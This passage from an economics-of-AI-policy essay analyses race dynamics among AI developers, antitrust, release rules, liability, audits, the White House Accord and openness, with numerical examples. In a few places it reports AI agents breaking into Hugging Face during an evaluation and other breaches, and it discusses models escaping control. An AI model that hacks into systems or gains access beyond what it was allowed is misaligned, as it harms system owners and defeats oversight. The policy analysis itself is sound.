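If more resources help only in a small market, a government might first reduce the number of developers and then support those that remain. In an interview with UChicago Harris, Dziuda recommends considering this combination so that developers "have room to pursue both safety and new capability".

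In the example, five developers with 0.2 units each produce a risk of 19.1 percent once AGI arrives.

- Giving all five a full unit raises it to 20.5 percent.
- Reducing their number to two, without extra support, lowers it to 16.0 percent.
- Reducing their number to two and giving each a full unit lowers it to 15.1 percent.

Support alone does harm, but it helps once the industry is small. A government that started with support because it was politically easier would make things worse if consolidation never followed.

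The ranking changes if the goal is to get through the next ten years. The probability of catastrophe in that period is about 8 percent with two developers who get no extra support and 14 percent with two well-supplied ones, because without the support AGI probably would not have arrived yet. The case for supporting the remaining developers is therefore strongest if AGI is coming soon whatever the government does.

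### What consolidation could cost

Assuming that developers are identical makes consolidation look simpler than it is. Mergers tend to favour companies with money and customers, which may not be the most careful ones. If the two well-supplied survivors in the example were each four percentage points more dangerous than the table assumes, there would be no benefit over having five developers.

Having fewer developers would also hurt customers, because two developers could charge higher prices than five could and would have less reason to serve people well. As with the polluting monopolist, greater market power would come with less danger. Gan's developers compete for a prize in a model without prices, so the results do not show how much customers would lose.

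Having fewer developers also means fewer people can check each other's claims. A rival has the skill to find a flaw in a competitor's model and a commercial reason to publicise it. Researchers who think their employer is reckless also have fewer places to go. The effect on learning about safety is less clear. Separate developers try different safety methods and can copy whatever works, while a merged developer can share all its findings internally without helping a competitor. Consolidation would harm learning most if everyone came to rely on a single method with an undiscovered flaw.

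The largest drawback could be political, and none of the four race models includes it. A government that depended on one or two developers for its defence or tax revenue might hesitate to stop them. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, has objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Cohere has an interest in keeping the market open, but that doesn't invalidate the objection.

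### Competition law and agreements to slow down

American competition authorities have tried to prevent the consolidation that these models sometimes favour. In June 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice divided responsibility for AI antitrust oversight. According to Mondaq's *FTC And DOJ Divide Responsibility Over AI Antitrust Oversight*, Jonathan Kanter, who then led the department's antitrust division, wanted to act "with urgency" against undue consolidation. That goal makes sense where the main danger is high prices, but in Gan's model an authority that added a fourth developer would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 81 percent.

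Developers could instead remain separate and agree to slow down together. This would reduce racing without putting the industry under one owner, and they could still compete for customers and on price. In September 2026 Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, answered that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. He thinks they want barriers that protect them from new competitors. Lawmakers and smaller technology companies have also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

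Ferguson's objection and the case for consolidation both rest on the fact that barriers to entry limit the number of developers. These barriers lower the risk in most of the cases above, and they also protect the profits of existing companies. An incumbent that asks for them could be doing so for either reason, or both.

Existing law seems to leave room for sharing safety information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement by the two authorities that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Kanter now argues that legitimate safety work needs no exemption. OpenAI takes the same view of its own safety talks with Anthropic and Google. Stanley Woodward, who now leads the antitrust division, has invited developers to bring him specific concerns.

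An agreement on speed is legally much riskier. The 2014 statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such a deal as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only partial protection. Under it, courts weigh the benefits of qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting against the harm to competition instead of presuming they are illegal.

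Agreements about safety can affect competition. The AI Central newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when its competitors' models reach the market. It adds that antitrust authorities withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have not replaced them, although they asked for comments in early 2026.

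Gan sees a case for treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output. An ordinary cartel raises prices by selling less. Under a common rule limiting research, developers would move compute from research to serving customers, so people could use existing models more but would wait longer for better ones. Gan does not claim that customers would gain overall or that an exemption would be harmless.

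A narrower proposal, from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, is further along. It would let developers share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the proposal has become part of an annual defence bill. As described, it covers information sharing and would not protect an agreement to slow down. But on October 7, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

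## Safety standards, waiting periods and audits

Governments can also regulate what developers release without limiting the number of developers or their compute. They can require a model to pass safety tests, make its developer wait before launching it, charge the developer for harm, or require outside audits. These rules do not limit the speed of research. Economists who study them mostly ask whether competition makes developers release models too early, and which rule would lead to a better release date.

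### Waiting periods and minimum standards

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that a compulsory wait meant to prevent hasty releases makes released models worse, while a minimum standard improves welfare. In its analysis, two developers each choose when to release a model, and the first to release gets more than half of the market. Quality rises with development time, and better models earn more and cause less harm.

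In Qi's main example, quality after t years is 1 − e^(−t), where 1 is a perfect model. Qi names no unit of time, but years are convenient because they make the discount rate 10 percent a year. The first to release gets 70 percent of the market. A developer without rivals would release after 2.40 years. With a rival, each gains by going slightly before the other, so the date moves forward until leading is worth no more than following:

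0.7 × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)) = 0.3 × 0.715

At about 0.38 years, a developer's payoff from releasing first equals its payoff from taking the smaller share and releasing at its own best date. Both developers therefore release models with only 32 percent of the possible quality.

The table gives Qi's results, with quality worked out from the formula. Welfare is the value of both models minus the harm they do.

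| Rule | Release, in years | Quality | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 32% | −0.59 |
| Waiting period of 0.19 years | 0.38 | 17% | −1.14 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 54% | 0.11 |
| Pledge that both developers keep | 2.40 | 91% | 0.70 |
| Best minimum standard | 2.64 | 93% | 0.71 |

Racing causes nearly all of the loss in this example. If two developers ignored harm completely but could trust each other to wait, the outcome would be almost as good as under the best standard.

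Qi argues against the waiting period because it can make a model worse without delaying its release. A developer must announce that its model is finished and then wait while regulators review it. The developer can't change the model during the review, so quality is fixed at the announcement. If both developers still aim to release at 0.38 years, a wait of 0.19 years (about ten weeks) makes them announce at 0.19 years, when quality is only 17 percent.

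The loss of quality depends on models being frozen during the wait. Qi says that if developers could keep improving their models, the wait would raise quality by giving them more development time. That may be too hopeful, since they could also announce sooner, keep working and release on the old date. But quality would not fall in either case. Qi therefore presents the backfire as one way a waiting period can fail, not as a case against all waiting periods.

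Even with a freeze, the proof has a gap. Qi assumes that developers keep the old release date, but the payoffs in the model do not support this. If a developer announces at time a and waits for a time w, it earns

e^(−0.1(a + w)) × (1 − e^(−a)) × its market share

The wait multiplies a developer's payoff by e^(−0.1w), whether it leads or follows. The factor cancels when a developer compares leading with following, so both developers should still announce at 0.38 years, then release at 0.57 years with the same quality. On those payoffs, the waiting period barely changes welfare, which rises from −0.587 to −0.576.

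A waiting period could still backfire if something outside the rule sets the deadline for release. Suppose a foreign rival will release its model after exactly one year. Without a waiting period, a developer that wants to be first would release just before then, at a quality of 63 percent. With a frozen wait of 0.19 years, it has to submit its model after 0.81 years, and quality falls to 55 percent. The danger Qi describes therefore seems most realistic when the waiting period binds only some competitors.

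An American executive order of June 2026 creates something close to a waiting period, but a voluntary one. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), it encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days. The wait could help even if the model does not improve in the meantime, because the operators can use the time to prepare their defences.

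A minimum standard avoids the problem of the freeze because it regulates the model's quality rather than its release date. Developers can keep working until their model passes, taking longer if development goes worse than expected. In Qi's example, a standard of 60 percent would delay release to 0.92 years and raise welfare from −0.59 to about 0.26. A standard above 93 percent would be stricter than optimal, but even a complete ban would be better than no rule, because the models do more harm than good when there is no rule.

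This result assumes that a regulator can measure quality and that more development always makes a model less harmful. But a frontier model may become more dangerous as it becomes more capable, so a useful standard would have to measure safety separately. Qi points out that European standards bodies have repeatedly missed deadlines for writing the technical standards behind the EU AI Act, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may just work as a delay.

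### Too much early release, or too little

In Qi's analysis, developers know how harmful their models are. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two developers that do not know this, and find that competition can also make them too hesitant to release. Each can release its model now or test it first and decide later, but a test may miss a safety problem. A release reveals whether the model is safe, and the developer withdraws it if it is unsafe. The two models tend to share flaws because the developers use similar methods. A developer that releases before its rival keeps more than half of the later market.

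This example applies their formulas to invented numbers to show how premature release happens. Each model has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. A safe model earns 1 in each period if it has the market to itself, while an unsafe one costs its developer 1 in liability. A developer that releases an untested model therefore loses 0.10 on average in the first period. If tests are perfect, they reveal everything that release would, so the two developers together do best by waiting.

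But suppose that a developer that goes first alone keeps 80 percent of the later market instead of half, which is worth an extra 0.30 to it if both models turn out to be safe. If the models share all their flaws, both are safe 45 percent of the time. The expected gain of 0.135 then exceeds the loss of 0.10, so both developers release untested models. If the flaws are independent, both models are safe only about 20 percent of the time, and the expected gain falls to 0.06. A developer would no longer go first alone, but it would still release if it expected its rival to, because the two would split the first-period loss. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of rush to a fear of missing out.

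When tests are poor, each developer may prefer to let the other take the risk of releasing first. Suppose two developers' models share all their flaws and have a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, tests catch three quarters of unsafe models, and the first to release keeps 60 percent of the later market. Each developer has an expected payoff of 0.10 if both release now and about 0.07 if both wait. If only one releases, it can expect 0.04 and the one that waits can expect 0.16. So neither releases, although both would be better off if they both did.

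Premature release is the greater worry for catastrophic risks. Choi and colleagues find that when an unsafe model would do great harm to society, it is best for nobody to release early, unless people care much more about the later period than the earlier one. Learning from a release also requires that the developer can withdraw the model before it does more damage, which might not be possible in a catastrophe.

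### How much of the harm a developer should pay for

Liability could correct a developer's incentives without a regulator choosing the date. A natural proposal is to make developers pay for all the harm they cause, but for a monopolist Choi and colleagues find that this is too much. Let p be the chance that a model is unsafe, B the developer's profit from a safe one, and C the additional benefit to customers. If the model is unsafe, society suffers harm D and the developer pays L. In the simplest case, with one period and no testing, the developer releases the model if

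(1 − p)B > pL

Society gains from the release if

(1 − p)(B + C) > pD

The two conditions agree for every p only if L/D = B/(B + C). The developer should pay a share of the harm equal to its share of the benefit. If it earns 1 while its customers gain 3, it should pay a quarter of the harm. Full liability would stop it from releasing some models that are worth their risk, because it would bear all of the harm and receive only a quarter of the benefit. Choi and colleagues set B to 1 and write the condition as L = D/(1 + C). They show that the same condition also aligns the choice between releasing a model now and testing it first.

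This is a second-best result, like the tax on the polluting monopolist. The developer is already cautious because it doesn't capture the full benefit, so the right charge is lower than the textbook one. With two developers, liability alone is not enough, because each still wants to release first. A government would also have to reduce the first-mover advantage or make the developers' models less alike. Choi and colleagues doubt that governments have good tools for either and see this as a reason for direct regulation.

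Liability deters the largest harms least, because a court can't collect more than a company owns. A developer worth a trillion dollars would lose no more from a ten-trillion-dollar disaster than from a one-trillion-dollar one, and nobody could sue it after a catastrophe that ended the legal system.

### When regulators cannot see what developers believe

A developer that can pay for the harm it causes may still not expect to have to. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, which is also not peer reviewed, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) consider a developer that is more optimistic about its model than the rest of society is. When the regulator can't observe how optimistic the developer is, taxes on harm fail to produce the best outcome.

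Suppose a regulator thinks a model has a 20 percent chance of causing harm worth 100, while its developer thinks the chance is 5 percent. Releasing the model is worth 10 to the developer and nothing to anyone else. On the regulator's estimate, the expected harm is 20, so the developer should not release it. But under a tax equal to the actual harm, the developer expects to pay only 5 and releases it.

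If the regulator knew this, it could charge four times the harm, and the developer would expect to pay 20. But a developer that shared the regulator's estimate would then expect to pay 80, so it would withhold a model worth 50 even though the expected harm is 20. If the regulator can't tell the two developers apart, no single tax rate works for both.

The regulator could avoid this problem by charging its own estimate of the harm, 20, before release. The developer would still decide whether to test the model first, based on what it expects the tests to show. An optimistic developer might expect good results that persuade the regulator to lower the charge.

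Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator decide on the release of an AI system in two stages. It first either allows full release or requires a test on a limited group of users. After a test, it decides from the results whether the developer may release the system widely or must withdraw it. In their model, this achieves the social optimum even if the regulator does not know what the developer believes. They define the optimum by society's beliefs, however, so a regulator that misjudges the danger will also make the wrong decision about release.

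Financial regulators use similar schemes called regulatory sandboxes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite the limited release of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, which suggests that a developer will sometimes hold back a model to learn about its dangers even when no rule requires it.

Their two-stage rule works partly because they assume that harm to bystanders grows with the number of users, so a small test does little damage. That assumption suits fraud or political polarisation, but a model that escapes its developer's control could do great harm with no users at all. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any release decision that a sandbox could have governed. The rules modelled by Qi and by Choi and colleagues also apply only from release.

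### Rules for companies that adapt a general model

A rule can also fail because it binds the wrong company. Developers often supply a general model to specialist companies, which adapt it for customers such as hospitals or law firms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak safety standard imposed only on the specialist can make the finished product less safe.

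A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. The developer adds safety to the general model, and then the specialist adds more. Customers pay an amount equal to the product's total safety, and the two companies split that revenue equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Left alone, each adds 0.25, because any more would cost the company more than its half of the extra revenue.

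| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, a standard of 0.4 on the specialist lowers safety even though the product already exceeds it. The developer can stop spending on safety because the specialist must now bring the product up to 0.4 without help. Any standard on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 also lowers safety, while a weaker one changes nothing.

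Stronger standards for both companies double the product's safety and raise each company's profit. Without them, each company does less safety work because it pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half of the revenue. With the standards, each company can rely on the other to do its share.

Laufer and colleagues prove that both effects occur in a broad class of cases where costs rise in this way, including many where safety work makes performance cheaper or somewhat more expensive. They also find that a standard on the developer alone never backfires, which is a reason to be suspicious of proposals to regulate only the uses of AI and not the general model. But they assume that customers pay for safety. Buyers of an AI legal assistant have little reason to pay extra to protect strangers from a loss of control, so the gains in profit may not carry over to catastrophic risks.

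### The White House Accord

The main American attempt to set safety practices for developers is a voluntary one. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* and Business Standard's *US AI accord* describe its four layers of controls and audits:

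- **Internal controls.** Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during development and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not hack into or otherwise gain unintended access to technical systems.
- **An internal team.** The team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This person or organisation independently assesses the same controls.
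- **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the process and receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

Because the controls cover development, they could catch dangers that arise before release. The promise to stop models from hacking applies to incidents like the one at Hugging Face. But according to Business Standard, the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards and best practices themselves.

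The accord carries no penalties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Its text leaves open whether governments should later turn the four layers into law. It covers only the companies that signed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip company AMD and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

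The government's immediate follow-up was mostly about terminology. An executive order signed the same day required agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he named no members and did not explain how it would work.

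### What more safety work achieves without a limit on speed

Gan uses the takeoff model to examine what the accord could achieve. The accord leaves each developer free to choose its research share, so a developer gains as much from arriving early as before. The accord could still lower risk if it led developers to do more safety research, so Gan imposes a higher safety share on all three.

| Compute spent on safety | Research share when racing | Catastrophe probability when racing | Catastrophe probability under a common rule on speed |
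|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In Gan's model, a fivefold increase in safety compute lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 21 percentage points. The reduction is limited partly because Gan assumes diminishing returns, so five times the compute makes safety learning only about 1.6 times as fast. Developers also race harder when the danger is lower. At a safety share of 25 percent, they put all their remaining compute into research and leave none for customers, and the takeoff period shrinks from 18 months to about 16. Gan's equations imply that the probability would have fallen to about 46 percent if developers had kept their research share at 50 percent. The faster race cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

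Gan finds a similar pattern if audits make safety research more productive instead of increasing the amount of it. When a given amount of safety research yields 25 percent more knowledge, the catastrophe probability would fall from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept their pace. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Across the higher yields Gan tries, this speedup cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

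Comparing 53.6 percent with 4.1 percent makes the safety share look weaker than it is as a practical policy. A common rule reaches about 4 percent only by stretching the takeoff period over several years, which governments may never accept. If the rule delays developers by at most 12 months and the safety share stays at the usual 5 percent, the probability is 47 percent. On Gan's numbers, a 25 percent safety share achieves about three quarters of the reduction from the 12-month rule without limiting speed. Governments could also combine the two policies.

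The accord does not require 25 percent, or any other amount, of safety research. So Gan's figure shows what a demanding rule on safety effort might achieve, rather than the accord's likely effect.

### What audits can add

An audit can reduce risk without adding to safety research, for example by finding a badly configured test like those behind Anthropic's three breaches before it causes an accident. Gan's model does not include this effect, because in it only safety knowledge and the pace of research change how dangerous a given AI model is. Gan also does not claim to measure how well monitoring and oversight work. If audits did lower the danger directly, developers might again respond by speeding up, but in Gan's examples this cancels only part of the gain.

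Outside audits also reduce the problem of developers grading their own work. A developer that wants to launch on time has an interest in a favourable result, and its staff may have missed flaws in a system they built. How much an auditor helps depends on its independence and access. Under the accord, each company can choose its own auditor, so it might prefer a lenient one. It also doesn't have to publish the results, so customers and rivals may be unable to tell a strict audit from a superficial one.

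Government reviews can be just as opaque. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called on the Trump administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. The letter argues that Congress needs full access to the framework as it considers its own rules, and that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews.

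Audits could be most valuable as preparation for a rule on the speed of development, because someone would have to check that no developer was secretly going faster than it allowed. Auditors who already have access to a developer's systems and have learned to test its claims without leaking its secrets would be well placed to do that. The accord would build only part of this capacity, because its auditors check safety controls, not how much compute developers use for research.

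Some governments have made safety duties binding. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as posing systemic risk. It places extra obligations on their developers, including testing the models against deliberate attacks and reporting serious incidents. The Act also requires high-risk uses of AI to be assessed before they reach the market, but the European Union has postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Illinois also legally requires audits, which the accord leaves to companies' promises.

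A company can't withdraw from these duties as it could from the accord, but it may be able to release a model elsewhere first. Qi warns that developers could avoid the European rules by doing so. Enforcement also requires people who understand frontier models. A policy paper on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu supports a call by AI experts to expand the safety unit of the EU's AI Office to 100 staff. Like the accord, the European duties leave each developer free to choose its pace of research.

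## Publishing capability findings

Gan finds that the race itself would slow if developers followed a common rule, or if every developer published its capability findings immediately. Publishing helps everyone build stronger models, but it could also take away a developer's reason to hurry, since nobody gains a lead from a discovery that rivals receive the same day.

People use "openness" for at least three practices. Publishing capability findings means explaining how to make models stronger. Releasing weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, lets anyone run and modify that model but doesn't explain how its developer made it. Disclosing capabilities tells outsiders how strong a developer's internal models are without helping anyone build one. Gan calls the first practice "open source", a term that in AI usually refers to released weights, so readers can easily apply the result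 to the wrong policy.

### Why sharing everything could slow developers down

When every developer publishes at once, they all work from one shared frontier. Its pace depends on their average research share, z. All of them arrive at the same date and face the same cumulative hazard, H(z), and each wins the prize with probability 1/N whatever it does. A little more research by one developer changes the logarithm of its expected payoff in proportion to

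(1/N) × [rτ(z) − H′(z)]

where r is the discount rate, τ(z) is the time that a little more research saves, and H′(z) is the hazard it adds. The developer stops when the bracket is zero. Since the value of a month, V, is H′/τ, this happens where V = r, which is also the condition for the best common rule.

In an example based on Gan's baseline, three developers have a research share of 50 percent, and one of them raises its share by a percentage point.

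| Effect on that developer | Findings private | Findings published at once |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 0.11 months sooner | 0.04 months sooner, along with its rivals |
| Gain, as a share of expected payoff | 0.31% | 0.01% |
| Loss from the added hazard | 0.31% | 0.31% |

The extra danger harms the developer equally in both cases, but its gain from research almost disappears, because research no longer improves its odds of winning and its own work makes up only a third of the shared effort. Each developer therefore cuts back on research until the average research share falls to 0.06 percent, the same level as under a common rule. If the only change were that research no longer improved the odds of winning, the average would be 0.33 percent.

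Gan's condition fixes only the average, so one developer could do all the research while the others wait for its results. This free-riding works against the race, much as the factory's monopoly held down its pollution. Economists usually consider free-riding a problem because it leaves an industry with too little research.

### Where the ideal breaks down

Gan writes that real publication falls short when developers publish late, keep some research private, or publish work that foreign rivals then use.

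Delaying publication gives the developer that made the discovery a head start. By Gan's numbers, arriving three months before two evenly matched rivals raises its chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 39 percent. A year's head start would raise it much more, so even late publication might weaken the contest somewhat.

Private research is harder to deal with because a developer that reads everyone else's findings and withholds its own can get ahead of them all. A voluntary promise to publish therefore has the same weakness as a voluntary promise to go slowly. Gan does not claim that developers would publish without enforcement. Enforcing publication might even be harder than enforcing a limit on research compute, because an inspector can count chips but may never learn of an idea that a developer kept secret.

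If the duty to publish applied only to domestic developers, foreign developers could legally do the same thing. Gan leaves foreign developers out of the model and notes that sharing findings only among domestic developers would require limiting foreign access. A finding that several large companies use would be hard to keep from the rest of the world.

The model gives every developer the same compute. In practice, a developer with more chips could use a published method sooner, and developers might compete more on hardware than on ideas. Gan also assumes that developers who share everything advance no faster than one of them would alone at the same research share. If three developers divided the work instead of duplicating it, the same compute could move the frontier about 1.7 times as fast. In the ideal case, they would use less compute instead. But if they published only part of their work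 and kept racing, sharing could speed up the race.

The most important assumption in Gan's result is that safety effort is fixed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. If publication erased the lead, any team could win by being slightly less careful than the others, and precautions would fall to zero. A developer that knows the same methods as another can still skip the tests the other carries out. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing discoveries could reduce enmity by building trust, but if sharing halved the lead, it would also have to halve the enmity to keep the risk the same.

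### What openness costs

Publication helps whoever is behind, including developers that take less care. In the earlier example, a cautious developer has a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and its rival has a 40 percent risk. If the cautious one has an 80 percent chance of arriving first, the total risk is 24 percent. If its published findings make the race even, the total rises to 30 percent. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of competing states, reports that when the states are only moderately adversarial, the one that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Helping it catch up could therefore lead a second state to use the technology.

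Openness may also discourage investment, since a developer earns less from a discovery it can't keep to itself. Gan's model can't measure this effect because its compute grows at a fixed rate. Lower investment would slow capability research, which may be welcome in a race, but it would also delay useful products and leave less money for safety work.

Releasing weights carries a further risk of misuse. Anyone who downloads them can try to train away the model's refusals, and the developer can't take the copies back. This undermines the case for releasing early to learn, which in Choi and colleagues' model depends on being able to withdraw an unsafe product. Releasing weights also does less than publishing findings to end a contest, because rivals can build on the finished model but the developer keeps the methods it needs for the next one.

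How much a release adds to the danger depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. On Artificial Analysis's index of model capability, the best closed model scored 58 in late September 2026 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, 2026). Xiaomi says that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the leading open-weight model, scores 46.3, ahead of GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44 (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, 2026). The gap is about 12 points, but it would have been about 7 against the closed models that led on September 7, so a single new model can change it considerably. Converting the gap into months would require a longer history of scores on the same version of the index, which Artificial Analysis revised on September 7.

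The comparison covers only released models. Developers hold stronger ones internally, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, so open weights probably trail the true frontier by more than the index shows. With a gap this large, releasing a middling model's weights adds little to what people can already download, while releasing a frontier model's would add a lot.

### Making internal capabilities visible

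A developer can disclose how capable its models are without giving away methods or weights. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to a case without such disclosure, in which each developer sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, L, when the rival deploys what it has built. A developer that stops pacing can then build a lead of (1 − g)L unnoticed, where g is the speed at which safety advances, and it keeps that lead for as long as both race.

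The result depends on where the effective hazard lies relative to the two cutoffs in their main model:

- Below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing.
- Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag.
- At or above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag, because racing is too dangerous to be worth it even unobserved.

Their formulas can be used to estimate how long a lag can be before pacing fails. Suppose the earlier example (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5) also has a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that is constant above the safety threshold. One unit of time is how long a developer takes to gain one unit of capability at full speed. Pacing can then be sustained with a lag of up to about 0.2 if the hazard is 0.7, and up to about 0.6 if it is 0.9. At the higher hazard, keeping the agreement is worth 0.40 to each developer, while cheating is worth 0.38 if the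 lag is 0.3 and 0.41 if the lag is 1. These parameters are illustrative, so the lags don't correspond to a number of months.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an evaluator such as METR working inside the company. Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Such evaluators would help sustain pacing only if rivals learned enough from them to notice cheating. Even then, disclosure would make pacing possible but not guarantee it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

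The extension probably understates the value of early disclosure in one respect. It assumes that a model creates no danger until it is deployed, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were dangerous before deployment.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They compare races in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Each team's capability is a random draw between 0 and μ, and a larger μ means that skill matters more relative to cutting precautions. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

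| Enmity | μ | Nobody's capability known | Each knows only its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams are safest when they don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result. Once they know their positions, two teams that are close together cut safety to get ahead of each other. But disclosure alone, the step from the fourth column to the fifth, can raise or lower the risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. If skill matters less and enmity is moderate, such risks are common, and the teams are safer when they can see each other's capability.

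Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, also find two opposing effects. Disclosure could lead rivals to compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or more if they learn that they are close.

Armstrong and colleagues disagree with Fudenberg and Koh mainly because their models treat timing differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' static model, teams choose their precautions once. They can't make an agreement, notice a breach and respond, so information can only help them calculate how much safety to give up. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, makes this point. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, developers act continuously, and information lets each one check that the other is still holding back.

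A second difference from the static model is that nobody currently knows which steps lead to transformative AI. Stafford and Trager (2022) argue in *The IAEA Solution* that information does harm in that model because teams know exactly what they must do to outdo each other, and because doing slightly more wins everything with certainty. Today, learning that a rival is close gives a developer less guidance than the model assumes, so disclosure looks more useful now than it might be near the end of a race, when the remaining steps are clearer.

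The effect of a disclosure seems to depend on what it reveals. An evaluator who confirms that a developer is keeping to an agreed pace gives its rivals the information they need to keep cooperating. A detailed ranking of unreleased models would also show a close follower how little it needs to cut back on safety to take the lead. Without an agreement to monitor, the ranking has fewer benefits to offset that danger.

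### Trading technology for restraint

Stafford and Trager's paper, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, treats technology as something a leader can trade. Two states do research that brings immediate benefits and may eventually produce transformative AI, but occasionally causes failures that harm both. Under the bargain, the follower stops its research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side breaks the deal, both return to what they would do without it, which may mean racing until one of them wins.

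The leader is guaranteed to win, and the follower gets technology without paying for the research. Both have fewer failures because only the leader experiments, and the follower receives methods the leader has already tried.

When the rewards for winning are high and ordinary advances are valuable enough to keep even a distant follower in the race, the bargain works only for medium-sized gaps. A follower that is very close would rather try to overtake. If the follower is very far behind, the leader expects to win anyway and would rather keep its discoveries. In one numerical example, the follower refuses at a gap of one discovery, the leader refuses at three or more, and both accept at two. If the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1, the bargain fails at two as well, because the leader then has too little to fear from a race. If ordinary advances are worth less, a large gap is not an obstacle,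 because a distant follower may give up without any deal.

Instead of sharing technology, a leader could pay the follower to stay out, but the gap would then grow until the follower posed no threat and the leader had no reason to keep paying. A follower that foresees this may refuse from the start. Sharing technology preserves the follower's ability to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep the bargain. The bargain can sometimes survive even if the leader can't observe secret research, or if the follower can't tell when the leader has made a discovery.

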